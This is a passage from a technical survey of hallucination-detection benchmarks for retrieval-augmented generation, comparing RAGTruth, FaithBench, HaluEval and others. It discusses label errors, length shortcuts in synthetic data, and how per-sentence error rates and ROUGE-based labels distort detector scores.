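Overall scores are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. Niu and colleagues pooled all the answers, which gives the error-filled business descriptions a large influence. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead averages the results of the three tasks. Averaging lowers the fine-tuned Llama's F1 from 78.7 to 71.8, while Qwen3-4B's average is 78.0. A reader who compared Qwen's average with Llama's pooled score would miss this 6.2-point improvement.

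Models without special training have come closer to the trained ones. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports an F1 of 74.5 for GPT-4o when it reasons step by step. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 after training in which one model generated hallucinations for another to detect. It was trained only on question answering, but its F1 on data-to-text was 9.2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, so at least some of what it learned carried over.

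Training on RAGTruth helps a detector much more on RAGTruth than on other data. Huang and Lane tested the original fine-tuned Llama on nine sets of span-labelled text. Its word-level F1 was 0.87 on RAGTruth's question answering but 0.35 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, a prompt-only judge, ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 across the six tasks. *RAGognizer* reports a similar drop for LettuceDetect, from an AUROC of 0.92 on RAGTruth's questions to between 0.61 and 0.77 on three other question-answering sets. A team whose answers don't resemble RAGTruth's should therefore give more weight to the scores of prompt-only judges, or test the trained detectors on its own data.

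Researchers still use RAGTruth widely. Papers from September and October 2026 that evaluate on it or build on it include *LEMON*, *SHAM-Bench*, *SOPO* (2026), and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *SOPO* trains a model to reason about which spans are wrong, while *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification* checks names and numbers against the retrieved text. *CORTEX* (2026) gives the main reason for using RAGTruth, which is that its authors knew of no other public RAG benchmark with hallucinations marked by people finely enough to score a detector word by word.

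### Errors that the annotators missed

Two later projects rechecked the labels and found many more hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both. For RAGTruth++, which the company Blue Guardrails released in 2025, two annotators independently reviewed 408 question-answering and summary responses. The number of spans marked as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues made the second set, RAGTruth-Enhance, from 2,675 test answers. A language model labeled every answer, and its labels differed from the original ones on 1,546. Two of the researchers then reviewed those cases and found at least one hallucination in each of 676 answers that the original annotators had labeled hallucination-free. In one example, the article said that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

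A detector loses points under RAGTruth's original labels for catching an error they leave unmarked. Detectors trained on those labels look worse when tested against the new ones in RAGTruth-Enhance. LettuceDetect's precision there was 0.91, but its recall was only 0.55, so it missed nearly half of the hallucinated answers. RT4CHART, which splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each one, had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.92.

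The increase partly reflects a stricter standard. One newly marked error is "John Doe" where the source has "Joe Doe", which many readers would let pass. The procedure may also favour detectors built on language models, since a language model flagged the answers that people rechecked. But Yu and colleagues also checked 70 of the answers it had not flagged, and found more than 98 per cent of the labels correct. Still, many of the additions, like the passenger count, are plain errors, and the original figure of 43.1 per cent is probably too low.

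### FaithBench and newer models

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* to fix the problem of dated models. They argued that if models hallucinate in different ways, a benchmark built from a few old ones captures only some kinds of error. Their benchmark consists of summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. They generally chose the smallest current model in a family, because more people use cheaper models.

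The summaries came from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, the company behind HHEM. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on them: HHEM, two other trained models, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. Removing passages with problems such as stray captions and advertisements left 66 passages and 660 summaries. The version that later papers use has 75 passages and 750 summaries.

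Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and gave each one of three labels:

- **Unwanted** spans contradict the passage, or add something that is neither in it nor known to be true.
- **Benign** spans are not in the passage, but common knowledge or logic supports them and a reader would accept them.
- **Questionable** spans are ones that reasonable people might classify differently.

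The benign label covers the true but unsupported statements that RAGTruth counts as errors, and it changes the results considerably. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, at 49 per cent. If benign and questionable ones count too, its rate is 84 per cent and it ties for seventh-lowest.

Detectors did badly on FaithBench. GPT-4-turbo had the best balanced accuracy at 58 per cent, GPT-4o had 56, and GPT-3.5 had 45, which is worse than guessing. But Bao and colleagues deliberately selected difficult cases, which partly guarantees low scores. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on it is 60 or 40 per cent.

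Tamber and colleagues' results show the effect of how FaithBench's cases were selected. They compared three GPT-4o prompts, and the one that scored best on RAGTruth's summaries (85 per cent) scored worst on FaithBench (62.5 per cent). Bao and colleagues had used GPT-4o with that same prompt to choose FaithBench's cases. Selection can't fully explain the low scores, because the MiniCheck models weren't used to choose cases and still scored only 50 to 55 per cent in the original test. FaithBench is good for finding a detector's weaknesses, but its scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary traffic, where many cases are easy. Bao and colleagues give the same warning about their rankings.

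FaithBench is also narrower than RAGTruth. It contains only summaries, and half of its passages are between 106 and 380 words long. The newest models it covers are now more than two years old, so it is becoming outdated in the same way.

### FaithJudge

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built on FaithBench, gives an LLM judge examples of errors that people have already found. To check a new summary, the judge is given other models' summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks and labels. In the test on FaithBench, it was given nine annotated summaries of an article and had to classify the tenth.

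The examples helped a great deal. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, had a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent with them and between 63 and 69 per cent without them, depending on the prompt. This test left out summaries with benign or questionable labels. When Tamber and colleagues put those back and counted them as hallucinated, the gain was from 65 to 78 per cent. The gains on RAGTruth were smaller:

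| Balanced accuracy of o3-mini (%) | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 75.1 | 85.1 |
| FaithBench, all summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 |

Some of the improvement may come from models repeating each other's mistakes. If two models make the same error about an article, the judge can find the second error by matching it to the first, which an annotator has already marked. More importantly, the method works only for documents where people have already annotated several answers. It can compare new models on a fixed set of articles, which is what Tamber and colleagues built it for, but it can't check the answer to a new request.

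Their comparison also shows how much the models have changed. They gave newer models 139 RAGTruth questions on which at least one of the original six models had hallucinated. FaithJudge flagged 17 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 7 from GPT-4o and 1 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because FaithJudge tends to miss hallucinations. But at a rate of 1 in 139, annotators would have to read almost 14,000 answers to collect 100 natural errors. That much reading is a strong reason to search for difficult cases, as Bao and colleagues did, or to go back to inserting errors deliberately. Half of the 74,285 new examples in Kovács and colleagues' 2026 benchmark contain an error that a language model inserted into a correct answer.

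## Are synthetic hallucinations easier to detect than natural ones?

Synthetic errors are a fair substitute for natural ones if both are about equally hard to detect. Detectors trained on labelled examples catch the synthetic errors in HaluEval much more easily than natural ones, probably because HaluEval's wrong answers are longer than its right ones. An LLM judge without such training does about as well on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors. HaluBench added errors made by slightly editing correct answers. These largely avoid the length problem, but there is little direct evidence on how hard they are to detect compared with natural errors.

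### The same detectors on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues presented the most direct comparison at the ACL conference in July 2026. They ran the same detectors on one dataset with synthetic errors, the question-answering part of HaluEval, and on three with natural errors: the question-answering part of RAGTruth, their own TRIVIA+, and Dolly, a small set of seven models' answers to web searches.

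They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each benchmark except Dolly. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an older model, as a judge with a plain prompt, a prompt containing three examples it had previously got wrong, and a prompt rewritten by an automatic tool. Finally, they ran SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with three new ones from another model. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row shows the score a detector would get by flagging every answer.

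| F1 | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
| Claude judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Claude judge, three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Claude judge, rewritten prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
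| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The worst detector on HaluEval did better than the best detector on the natural sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that errors written on request are easier to detect and that they make "deceptive benchmarks".

But the benchmarks differ in more than the source of their errors. HaluEval also has shorter contexts, shorter answers and more training examples. Context length doesn't explain much of the gap for the fine-tuned Mistral, which still scored only 0.725 on the TRIVIA+ items with contexts under 1,000 characters. The scores for Mistral and SelfCheckGPT are also somewhat inflated on all four sets, because Chen and colleagues picked the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the test data.

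### How much of the gap is prevalence?

HaluEval's prevalence of 50 per cent would raise its F1 scores even for a detector that worked equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth. To remove this effect, one can take a detector's recall R and false-alarm rate f (the share of faithful answers that it flags) on HaluEval and work out its F1 at another prevalence p:

F1 = 2pR / (pR + (1 − p)f + p)

The Claude judge caught 87.2 per cent of HaluEval's wrong answers and, judging by the published precision, flagged about 24 per cent of the right ones. At RAGTruth's hallucination prevalence of 17.8 per cent, those rates would give an F1 of 0.58. The judge's actual F1 on RAGTruth was 0.617, so its advantage on HaluEval disappears and slightly reverses when prevalence is held equal.

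The correction barely changes the fine-tuned Mistral's score. The model detected 99.3 per cent of HaluEval's wrong answers with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, so its F1 would still be 0.99 at RAGTruth's prevalence. SelfCheckGPT with Claude falls in between, with a corrected score of about 0.72 against an actual 0.346 on RAGTruth. Roughly 70 per cent of the original gap remains.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, gives the same picture. (For the judge, which answers only yes or no, it equals balanced accuracy.)

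| AUROC | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.999 | 0.871 | – | 0.777 |
| Claude judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.692 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.708 | 0.729 |

The judge did worse on TRIVIA+ and especially Dolly than on either HaluEval or RAGTruth. Its performance varied more among the three natural sets than between RAGTruth and the synthetic HaluEval. Whether an error is natural or synthetic is evidently only one of the things that affect how hard it is to detect.

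SelfCheckGPT's drop on RAGTruth is probably due to the difference in answer type. A HaluEval question has one short right answer, which a good model will find in the passage each time, so a wrong answer clearly differs from newly sampled ones. RAGTruth's answers are paragraphs, and two faithful paragraphs can easily mention different details, so a difference between samples doesn't necessarily indicate a hallucination.

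### Length gives HaluEval's wrong answers away

Chen and colleagues also used a separate language model to turn the answers into numerical representations, which they plotted. HaluEval's wrong answers sat apart from its right ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the two kinds overlapped. The plot can't show which feature separates HaluEval's right and wrong answers, but length is the obvious candidate.

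Ravi and colleagues reprint a HaluEval item in which the passage describes two New York skyscrapers, 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue, and the question is which city they are in. The hallucinated answer is 67 characters long: "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." A correct answer in the HotpotQA style, copied from the passage, would be "New York City", which is 13 characters.

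A detector could label this item correctly by comparing "Albany" with the passage. It could also do so without seeing the passage, using only the form of the answer, which is a full sentence that repeats the question's words and ends with a full stop.

This wrong answer is ten words longer than the right one, about twice the extra length ChatGPT's instructions allowed. If both of ChatGPT's wrong answers were full sentences, having it pick the better one would not remove that clue.

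Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja calculated how well answer length alone identifies hallucinations in HaluEval (TurnTrout, 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*). For question answering, flagging every answer longer than 27 characters is right 93.3 per cent of the time. They chose the cut-off to fit the data, so no other single length cut-off would do better on it.

The rule uses neither the question nor the passage, yet it beats the Claude judge, which had both and was 81.5 per cent accurate in Chen and colleagues' test. It also beats both versions of SelfCheckGPT, which were about 87 per cent accurate. Only the fine-tuned Mistral did better, with 99.6 per cent. We can't tell from its HaluEval score whether Mistral picked up further clues of style or checked some answers properly.

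Length doesn't help a detector with every item. In the question about the Royal Spa Centre, "Conservative" and "Labour Party" both have 12 characters, so a detector has to know or look up the right party. A set made only of such pairs would be a much better test.

The other synthetic parts of HaluEval have the same flaw to a lesser degree. The best length rule is 82.6 per cent accurate on dialogues and 67.4 per cent on summaries, compared with 72.4 and 58.5 per cent for ChatGPT in the original tests. *HaluEval* attributes the models' poor results to wrong samples that closely resemble the right ones and differ only in key facts, but the lengths contradict that explanation for most of the question-answering items. TurnTrout advises researchers not to use HaluEval at all.

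### Surface clues in other benchmarks

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for similar clues in other benchmarks. Their text-only baseline measures how much the wording of an item's hallucinated answer overlaps with its reference answer, giving more weight to rare words and using no model's internal states. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the baseline detects hallucinations no better than chance.

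| Benchmark | AUROC of the text-only baseline |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 |
| Legal (questions about court cases) | 0.89 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 |

These figures are weaker evidence than the length rule because the baseline needs both the right and the wrong answer, whereas a detector in use has only one answer and no reference to compare it with. A high score shows that the two answers differ in wording, but a detector couldn't necessarily exploit that difference. The ranking of the benchmarks is still informative, and HaluEval ranks worst.

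Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a hallucination detector called DRIFT, a probe that uses the changes in a model's activations between four of its upper layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers, but fell to 0.62 when they replaced those with answers that a model had written freely.

They attribute most of that drop to how HaluEval was built. The true share may be smaller, since natural errors could be harder to detect for other reasons too. How they presented the data may also be part of the problem. They describe HaluEval as putting the right and wrong answers into one prompt, but *HaluEval*'s own test gives a model only one of the two. A probe given both answers has an even easier shortcut.

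Their results for the two remaining benchmarks also need care. HaluBench is mostly HaluEval, so DRIFT's AUROC of 0.91 there may be partly inflated for the same reason, although they treat HaluBench as a set of freely written answers and count the score as genuine detection.

DRIFT scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, and most of the other methods were also close to guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read activations. But the errors can be detected from the text, since the Claude judge scored 0.83 on RAGTruth's questions and the fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.87. DRIFT uses 49,164 numbers for each answer but was trained on only about 400 RAGTruth answers, so a shortage of training data could explain much of its failure.

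### Why trained detectors benefit most

A detector learns to use whatever predicts the labels in its training data. In HaluEval, answer length predicts the label almost perfectly and is much easier to learn than comparing claims with a passage. A detector trained on half of HaluEval can use the same shortcut on the other half, so testing on held-out data doesn't guard against it.

Probes are trained detectors too, even though their input is a model's activations. DRIFT averages the activations over all the words of an answer, and this average could easily reflect whether the answer is a bare name or a sentence. By contrast, MIND, HaloScope and HalluShift use internal states but no labels, so they could not learn that long answers are wrong. They scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on HaluEval in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests.

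Trained detectors don't always learn the shortcut. SAPLMA, a trained probe that uses the activations at a single word, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval but 0.91 on HaluBench, so the effect of a benchmark's flaws depends on what information a detector receives.

A judge that is only prompted has never seen HaluEval's labels. The Claude judge seems to have made little use of answer length, since it flagged about 24 per cent of the correct answers even though correct answers are mostly very short. Giving it three labelled examples raised its F1 by only 0.003. A prompted judge's HaluEval score is therefore still a rough measure of whether it can check short answers against short passages, but a fine-tuned detector's score provides very little evidence of whether it can check answers at all.

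The gap between the fine-tuned Mistral and the judge depends on the benchmark. Mistral's F1 is 0.17 higher on HaluEval but only 0.05 higher on RAGTruth, and the judge is ahead by 0.03 on TRIVIA+. A team that chose its detector based on HaluEval would pay for training and might end up with the worse detector.

### The case for small edits

Length should be much less of a clue in the HaluBench answers that Ravi and colleagues had GPT-4o edit. One PubMedQA item asks whether variable blood pressure in childhood is linked to high blood pressure in adults. The hallucinated answer starts with "No" and explains in a full sentence that childhood readings do not predict the adult condition. A correct answer would be similar in wording and length, but with the conclusion reversed.

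Edits can leave other clues. A FinanceBench question asks for PepsiCo's fixed-asset turnover ratio, rounded to two decimal places, and the altered answer is "3.7%". This ratio is normally written without a percent sign. A detector could reject the answer for its percent sign or its single decimal place without checking the accounts.

Ravi and colleagues found that their edits were challenging for LLM judges. GPT-4o's accuracy can't show whether these edits are harder to detect than natural errors, because a detector that never flags anything would score 50 per cent on the edited subsets and 82 per cent on RAGTruth. Recall and false-alarm rates for each subset would allow a proper comparison.

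Some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may also be labelling errors. Human annotators checked 50 items from each edited subset and agreed with 92 per cent of the labels for DROP. GPT-4o disagreed with about 16 per cent of the DROP labels, so wrong labels could account for up to half of its apparent errors on that subset.

The text-only AUROC of 0.77 for HaluBench doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from a mixture of HaluEval's answers and edited ones. A simple test of whether the edits leave usable clues would be to run a length rule and a text-only classifier on the four edited subsets alone.

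### The case for planting errors in long documents

Another advantage of planted errors is that the benchmark's builder knows where they are and what kind they are. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, uses this with source texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. An annotator looking for natural errors at that length would have to remember much of a novel while checking every sentence of a summary.

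For one part of the benchmark, the researchers extracted names, organizations and numbers from human-written summaries. They then had language models rewrite the summaries to include up to three of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong number, a reversed cause or an invented event. This kept the eight kinds roughly balanced at every length. With natural errors, rare kinds would have too few examples to measure well how often a detector finds them.

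Planting hallucinations also makes checking easier. Two annotators reviewed 204 of the test summaries, with a faithful summary next to each hallucinated one, so they could check the sentences that differed instead of rereading everything. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was 0.902.

Besides planting errors, the researchers collected ordinary summaries from three language models, had two stronger models assess them, and let a third make the final decision. They wanted to capture errors that models actually make, but the resulting labels come mainly from other models. A benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors can report a detector's score on each, and a large difference between the scores would suggest that the planted errors may not represent natural ones well.

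### Do detectors trained on synthetic errors catch natural ones?

Synthetic errors could be useful for training even if they are poor test material. Two papers from 2026 tested this outside RAG, with fairly encouraging results.

*HalluPeer* (2026) studies false statements in reviews of scientific papers. It trained detectors on reviews in which Qwen3-32B had planted errors, then tested them on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models. F1 on the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors had not simply learned Qwen's habits. But all three models followed the same instructions, so the detectors could still have learned clues that the procedure leaves regardless of the model.

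The researchers then searched 1,161 real conference reviews and found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1 per cent. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only around 7 per cent of its flags were correct. The sample is also too small to show that the detector rarely misses natural hallucinations, since one that catches 86 per cent of them would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all 20.

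*Lost in Speech* (2026) covers false articles in Russian and Kazakh. Its two best classifiers, trained only on synthetic examples, did at least as well on real false articles as on the synthetic test set. One scored a macro F1 of 0.819 on real Russian articles and 0.786 on synthetic ones.

In the researchers' synthetic data, people had written the true articles and a model had written the false ones, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing machine-written text. To test whether classifiers were detecting falsehood or authorship, the researchers added false articles written by people and 290 faithful rewrites by a language model. One classifier flagged all the false articles written by people and 35 per cent of the true ones, so it had learned to detect falsehood to some extent. But the researchers conclude that the synthetic scores overstate this ability, and that some models rely on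 authorship more than others.

In HaluEval, crowd workers wrote the correct answers and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so a detector could score well by flagging machine-written text. In a RAG system, a language model writes every answer, so that detector would flag correct and hallucinated answers alike.

Evidence from RAG is mixed. Training on deliberate errors brought the small model in *Hallucination Self-Play* about level with GPT-4o on RAGTruth, but Lynx's training, which included many edited answers, made it less accurate on that benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that DRIFT, trained on HaluEval, scored 0.51 on RAGTruth, which is no better than guessing. The version trained on RAGTruth did no better, so the result provides little evidence about transfer.

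### Which kinds of synthesis hold up?

The evidence particularly discredits pairing a short right answer from an existing dataset with a new wrong answer written by a chat model. HaluEval's question-answering part should not be used to test detectors trained on it or on data made in the same way. Benchmarks in which people wrote all the faithful texts and a model wrote all the false ones are suspect for the same reason, even when the texts match in length.

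Benchmark builders can avoid the authorship problem by having a model write both the faithful and the hallucinated answers. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues did this in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, rewriting a system's responses into faithful and hallucinated versions. A small model they trained on the results was more accurate than the best detectors of the time that had no task-specific training. Making small edits to a model-written answer is close to the same design. HaluBench, however, took its original answers from existing datasets, so a model had altered only the hallucinated ones.

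*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, calls data semi-natural if the errors are a model's own but the benchmark's builder made them more likely. PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer a question, so the model makes something up. HaluEval-Wild selects real user requests that tend to cause errors. Withholding the text takes little effort and leaves no signs of editing. However, a model that answers without a passage will mostly invent things, and RAG systems also need detectors that catch misreadings of a passage the model did have.

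*Mycelium* warns that good results on synthetic data do not necessarily carry over to natural errors. Two of the checks recommended in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* would show whether a given detector's results do. One is to compare the detector with naive classifiers that use only simple features of the training set, such as answer length in HaluEval. The other is to train on one dataset and test on another, such as the reading-comprehension set SQuAD and then RAGTruth. The second check applies even to detectors that need no labels, because researchers tune the settings of some, such as ReDeEP, separately for each dataset.

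## What does a short extracted answer fail to test?

A short extracted answer makes one claim, but a ten-sentence answer from a RAG system makes many, and one unsupported clause may be enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated. A detector has to find that clause without raising false alarms about the rest, and a benchmark of short answers can't measure how well it does this. Researchers have also used short reference answers to label much longer answers by counting shared words, which has distorted many published detector scores.

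### What a longer answer demands

Yu and colleagues explain their detector, RT4CHART, using a company's free-trial policy as an example. The context says that the trial lasts 14 days and that users may request one seven-day extension. Only new users on the free-trial plan are eligible for the extension, and they must verify their identity first. A user asks for the rules, and the system replies with one long sentence that makes five claims. A short-answer benchmark might instead ask how long the trial lasts, and a detector would only have to compare "14 days" with one sentence in the context.

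| Claim | What the policy says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users are eligible | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Users must verify their identity | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | The same | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | The same, but spread over three sentences | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Nothing | Unsupported |

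To produce this table, a detector must first split the answer into claims. RT4CHART uses a language model to do this without showing it the policy, so the policy can't influence how the model words the claims. The model has to keep qualifiers such as "verified" and "one", because a claim without them might get a different verdict. It also has to skip text that makes no factual claim, such as opinions and instructions. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) reports an average of 9.9 claims per answer in a set of long Chinese answers.

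Pronouns are another difficulty, because a detector can't check "it lasts 14 days" without identifying what "it" refers to. *MiniCheck* tested having GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they made sense alone. The rewriting changed between 11 and 57 per cent of the claims, depending on the dataset, but GPT-4's average score as a fact-checker stayed at 75.3. Splitting sentences into smaller claims added only 0.3 points. Rewriting probably didn't help because a good model can infer what a pronoun means when it already has the right document. *MiniCheck* still recommends rewriting for RAG, where a detector may have to search for the document first. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In a comparison in *TriQua* (2026), the method whose claims stood alone best also produced more claims that didn't follow from the original text.

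The detector then has to match each claim to evidence. RT4CHART first compares claims with small overlapping pieces of the context. If the pieces are two sentences long, none contains all the evidence for the seven-day extension, so the first pass labels that claim unsupported. A second pass over the whole policy corrects that label.

The detector may also have to locate the faulty words. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark the hallucinated words directly, without splitting the answer. On RAGTruth++, the relabelled part of RAGTruth, it scored an F1 of 0.73 for whole answers but only 0.08 for the marked words. RT4CHART, which used the same model, scored 0.78 and 0.40. In a one-word answer, the error is the whole answer, so a short-answer benchmark would not expose this weakness.

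The same test gives some idea of how much splitting answers into claims helps to detect hallucinated answers. RT4CHART caught 72 per cent of them, while HHEM, which scores each answer as a whole, caught 27 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that checking claims separately catches partly wrong answers that whole-answer detectors miss. But the direct prompt caught 63 per cent without splitting them, so most of HHEM's shortfall probably comes from the model itself or from its fixed cut-off of 0.5.

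### How small error rates add up

After checking each claim or sentence, a detector has to combine the verdicts. The usual rule is that one faulty sentence fails the whole answer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it wrongly flags a fully supported answer of n sentences is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 3 per cent and ten sentences, this is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent.

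| Wrongly flagged sentences | 1-sentence answers wrongly flagged | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

To keep false alarms on ten-sentence answers down to 5 per cent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one supported sentence in 200.

Precision falls sharply when answers are longer. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of good sentences and catches 75 per cent of faulty ones. Given 1,000 one-sentence answers, 200 of them faulty, it flags 150 faulty answers and 24 good ones, for a precision of 0.86. Given 1,000 ten-sentence answers, 200 of them containing one faulty sentence, it flags about 162 faulty answers and 210 good ones, for a precision of 0.44. Recall rises from 0.75 to 0.81, but only because the detector sometimes flags a faulty answer for the wrong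 sentence.

A detector's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If it misreads a table, for example, it may wrongly flag every sentence based on that table. Suppose it wrongly flags 3 per cent of sentences. The share of good ten-sentence answers that it flags could be as low as 3 per cent, if it wrongly flags all ten sentences in each of those answers, or as high as 30 per cent, if it wrongly flags only one in each. Fully independent mistakes would put the share near the top of that range. In practice, at least some detectors do raise more false alarms on longer answers. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), which introduces a detector based on the part of an answer where the model was least confident, reports that the detector's false-alarm rate rises for the longest answers.

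A language model's own errors add up in the same way. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why a low error rate per claim can still leave many memos with at least one error. *AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, counts a claim as hallucinated if the agent's records don't support it and outside evidence refutes it. The test reports the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim.

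### Should one bad sentence fail the whole answer?

Under the strict rule, one bad sentence is enough to flag an answer, even if the other nine are good. This suits a team deciding which answers a person should check before anyone relies on them. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* treats its own version of the rule as a trigger for checking, and notes that a memo with one contradicted claim may otherwise be correct.

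For the detector above, requiring two flagged sentences instead of one would cut false alarms on ten-sentence answers from 26 per cent to about 3 per cent. But the detector would then catch only about 19 per cent of answers with one faulty sentence, down from 81 per cent. The rule would therefore be of little use if most bad answers contain a single error.

Another option is to score the share of supported claims, as Ragas does. This counts every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score as much as a wrong adjective.

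*AgenticFinBench* scores each answer out of 100 and deducts more for errors with worse consequences. It deducts 3 points for a minor error that doesn't affect what the user asked, 12 for one that weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion. An error of the last kind also caps the score at 60. If several false claims come from the same mistake, the answer loses points only once. This is closer to how a reader would judge an answer, but someone has to decide how serious each error is. People may disagree about that more than about whether the context supports a claim.

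Some measures also give higher scores to answers that say more. F1@K combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of K. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* to score long answers to questions about Wikipedia topics, with a target of 32, and counted any answer below 0.5 as an error. By that rule, an answer with ten claims, all supported, fails with a score of 0.48, while an answer with 40 claims, ten of them unsupported, passes with 0.83. F1@K would therefore be a poor label for a hallucination detector in RAG, though it may be a reasonable measure of how informative an article is.

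### Why word overlap penalises long answers

In many papers on hallucination detection, researchers have a model answer questions from an existing dataset and compare each answer with the dataset's short reference answer instead of checking the answer's claims. They often use ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score is their F1. They label the answer a hallucination if the score falls below a cut-off, usually between 0.3 and 0.5.

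*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives an example of how scoring by word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so the two share only one word. Recall is 1, but precision is 1/12, so the F1 is 0.15 and the answer counts as a hallucination.

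More generally, if an answer of L words contains the whole of an m-word reference, then

ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (m + L)

With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.3, any correct answer longer than five words counts as a hallucination. With a cut-off of 0.5, the limit is three words. But a wrong answer can pass if it is worded like the reference. Another question in the paper asks how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had. The reference is "24 episodes", and the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

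### The Illusion of Progress

Janiak and colleagues measured how much such labels distort detector scores. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which contains Google searches. They ran six detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in a model's word probabilities, its internal states or its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference by meaning.

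The two methods gave very different scores for Mistral, which often did not follow the instruction to be brief. On NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt, its accuracy was 7.8 per cent according to ROUGE and 39.0 per cent according to the judge. ROUGE therefore marked wrong at least four fifths of the answers that the judge marked correct.

The table shows the AUROC on those answers for four of the detectors and for a simple rule that treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

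| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore (internal states over repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank (internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |

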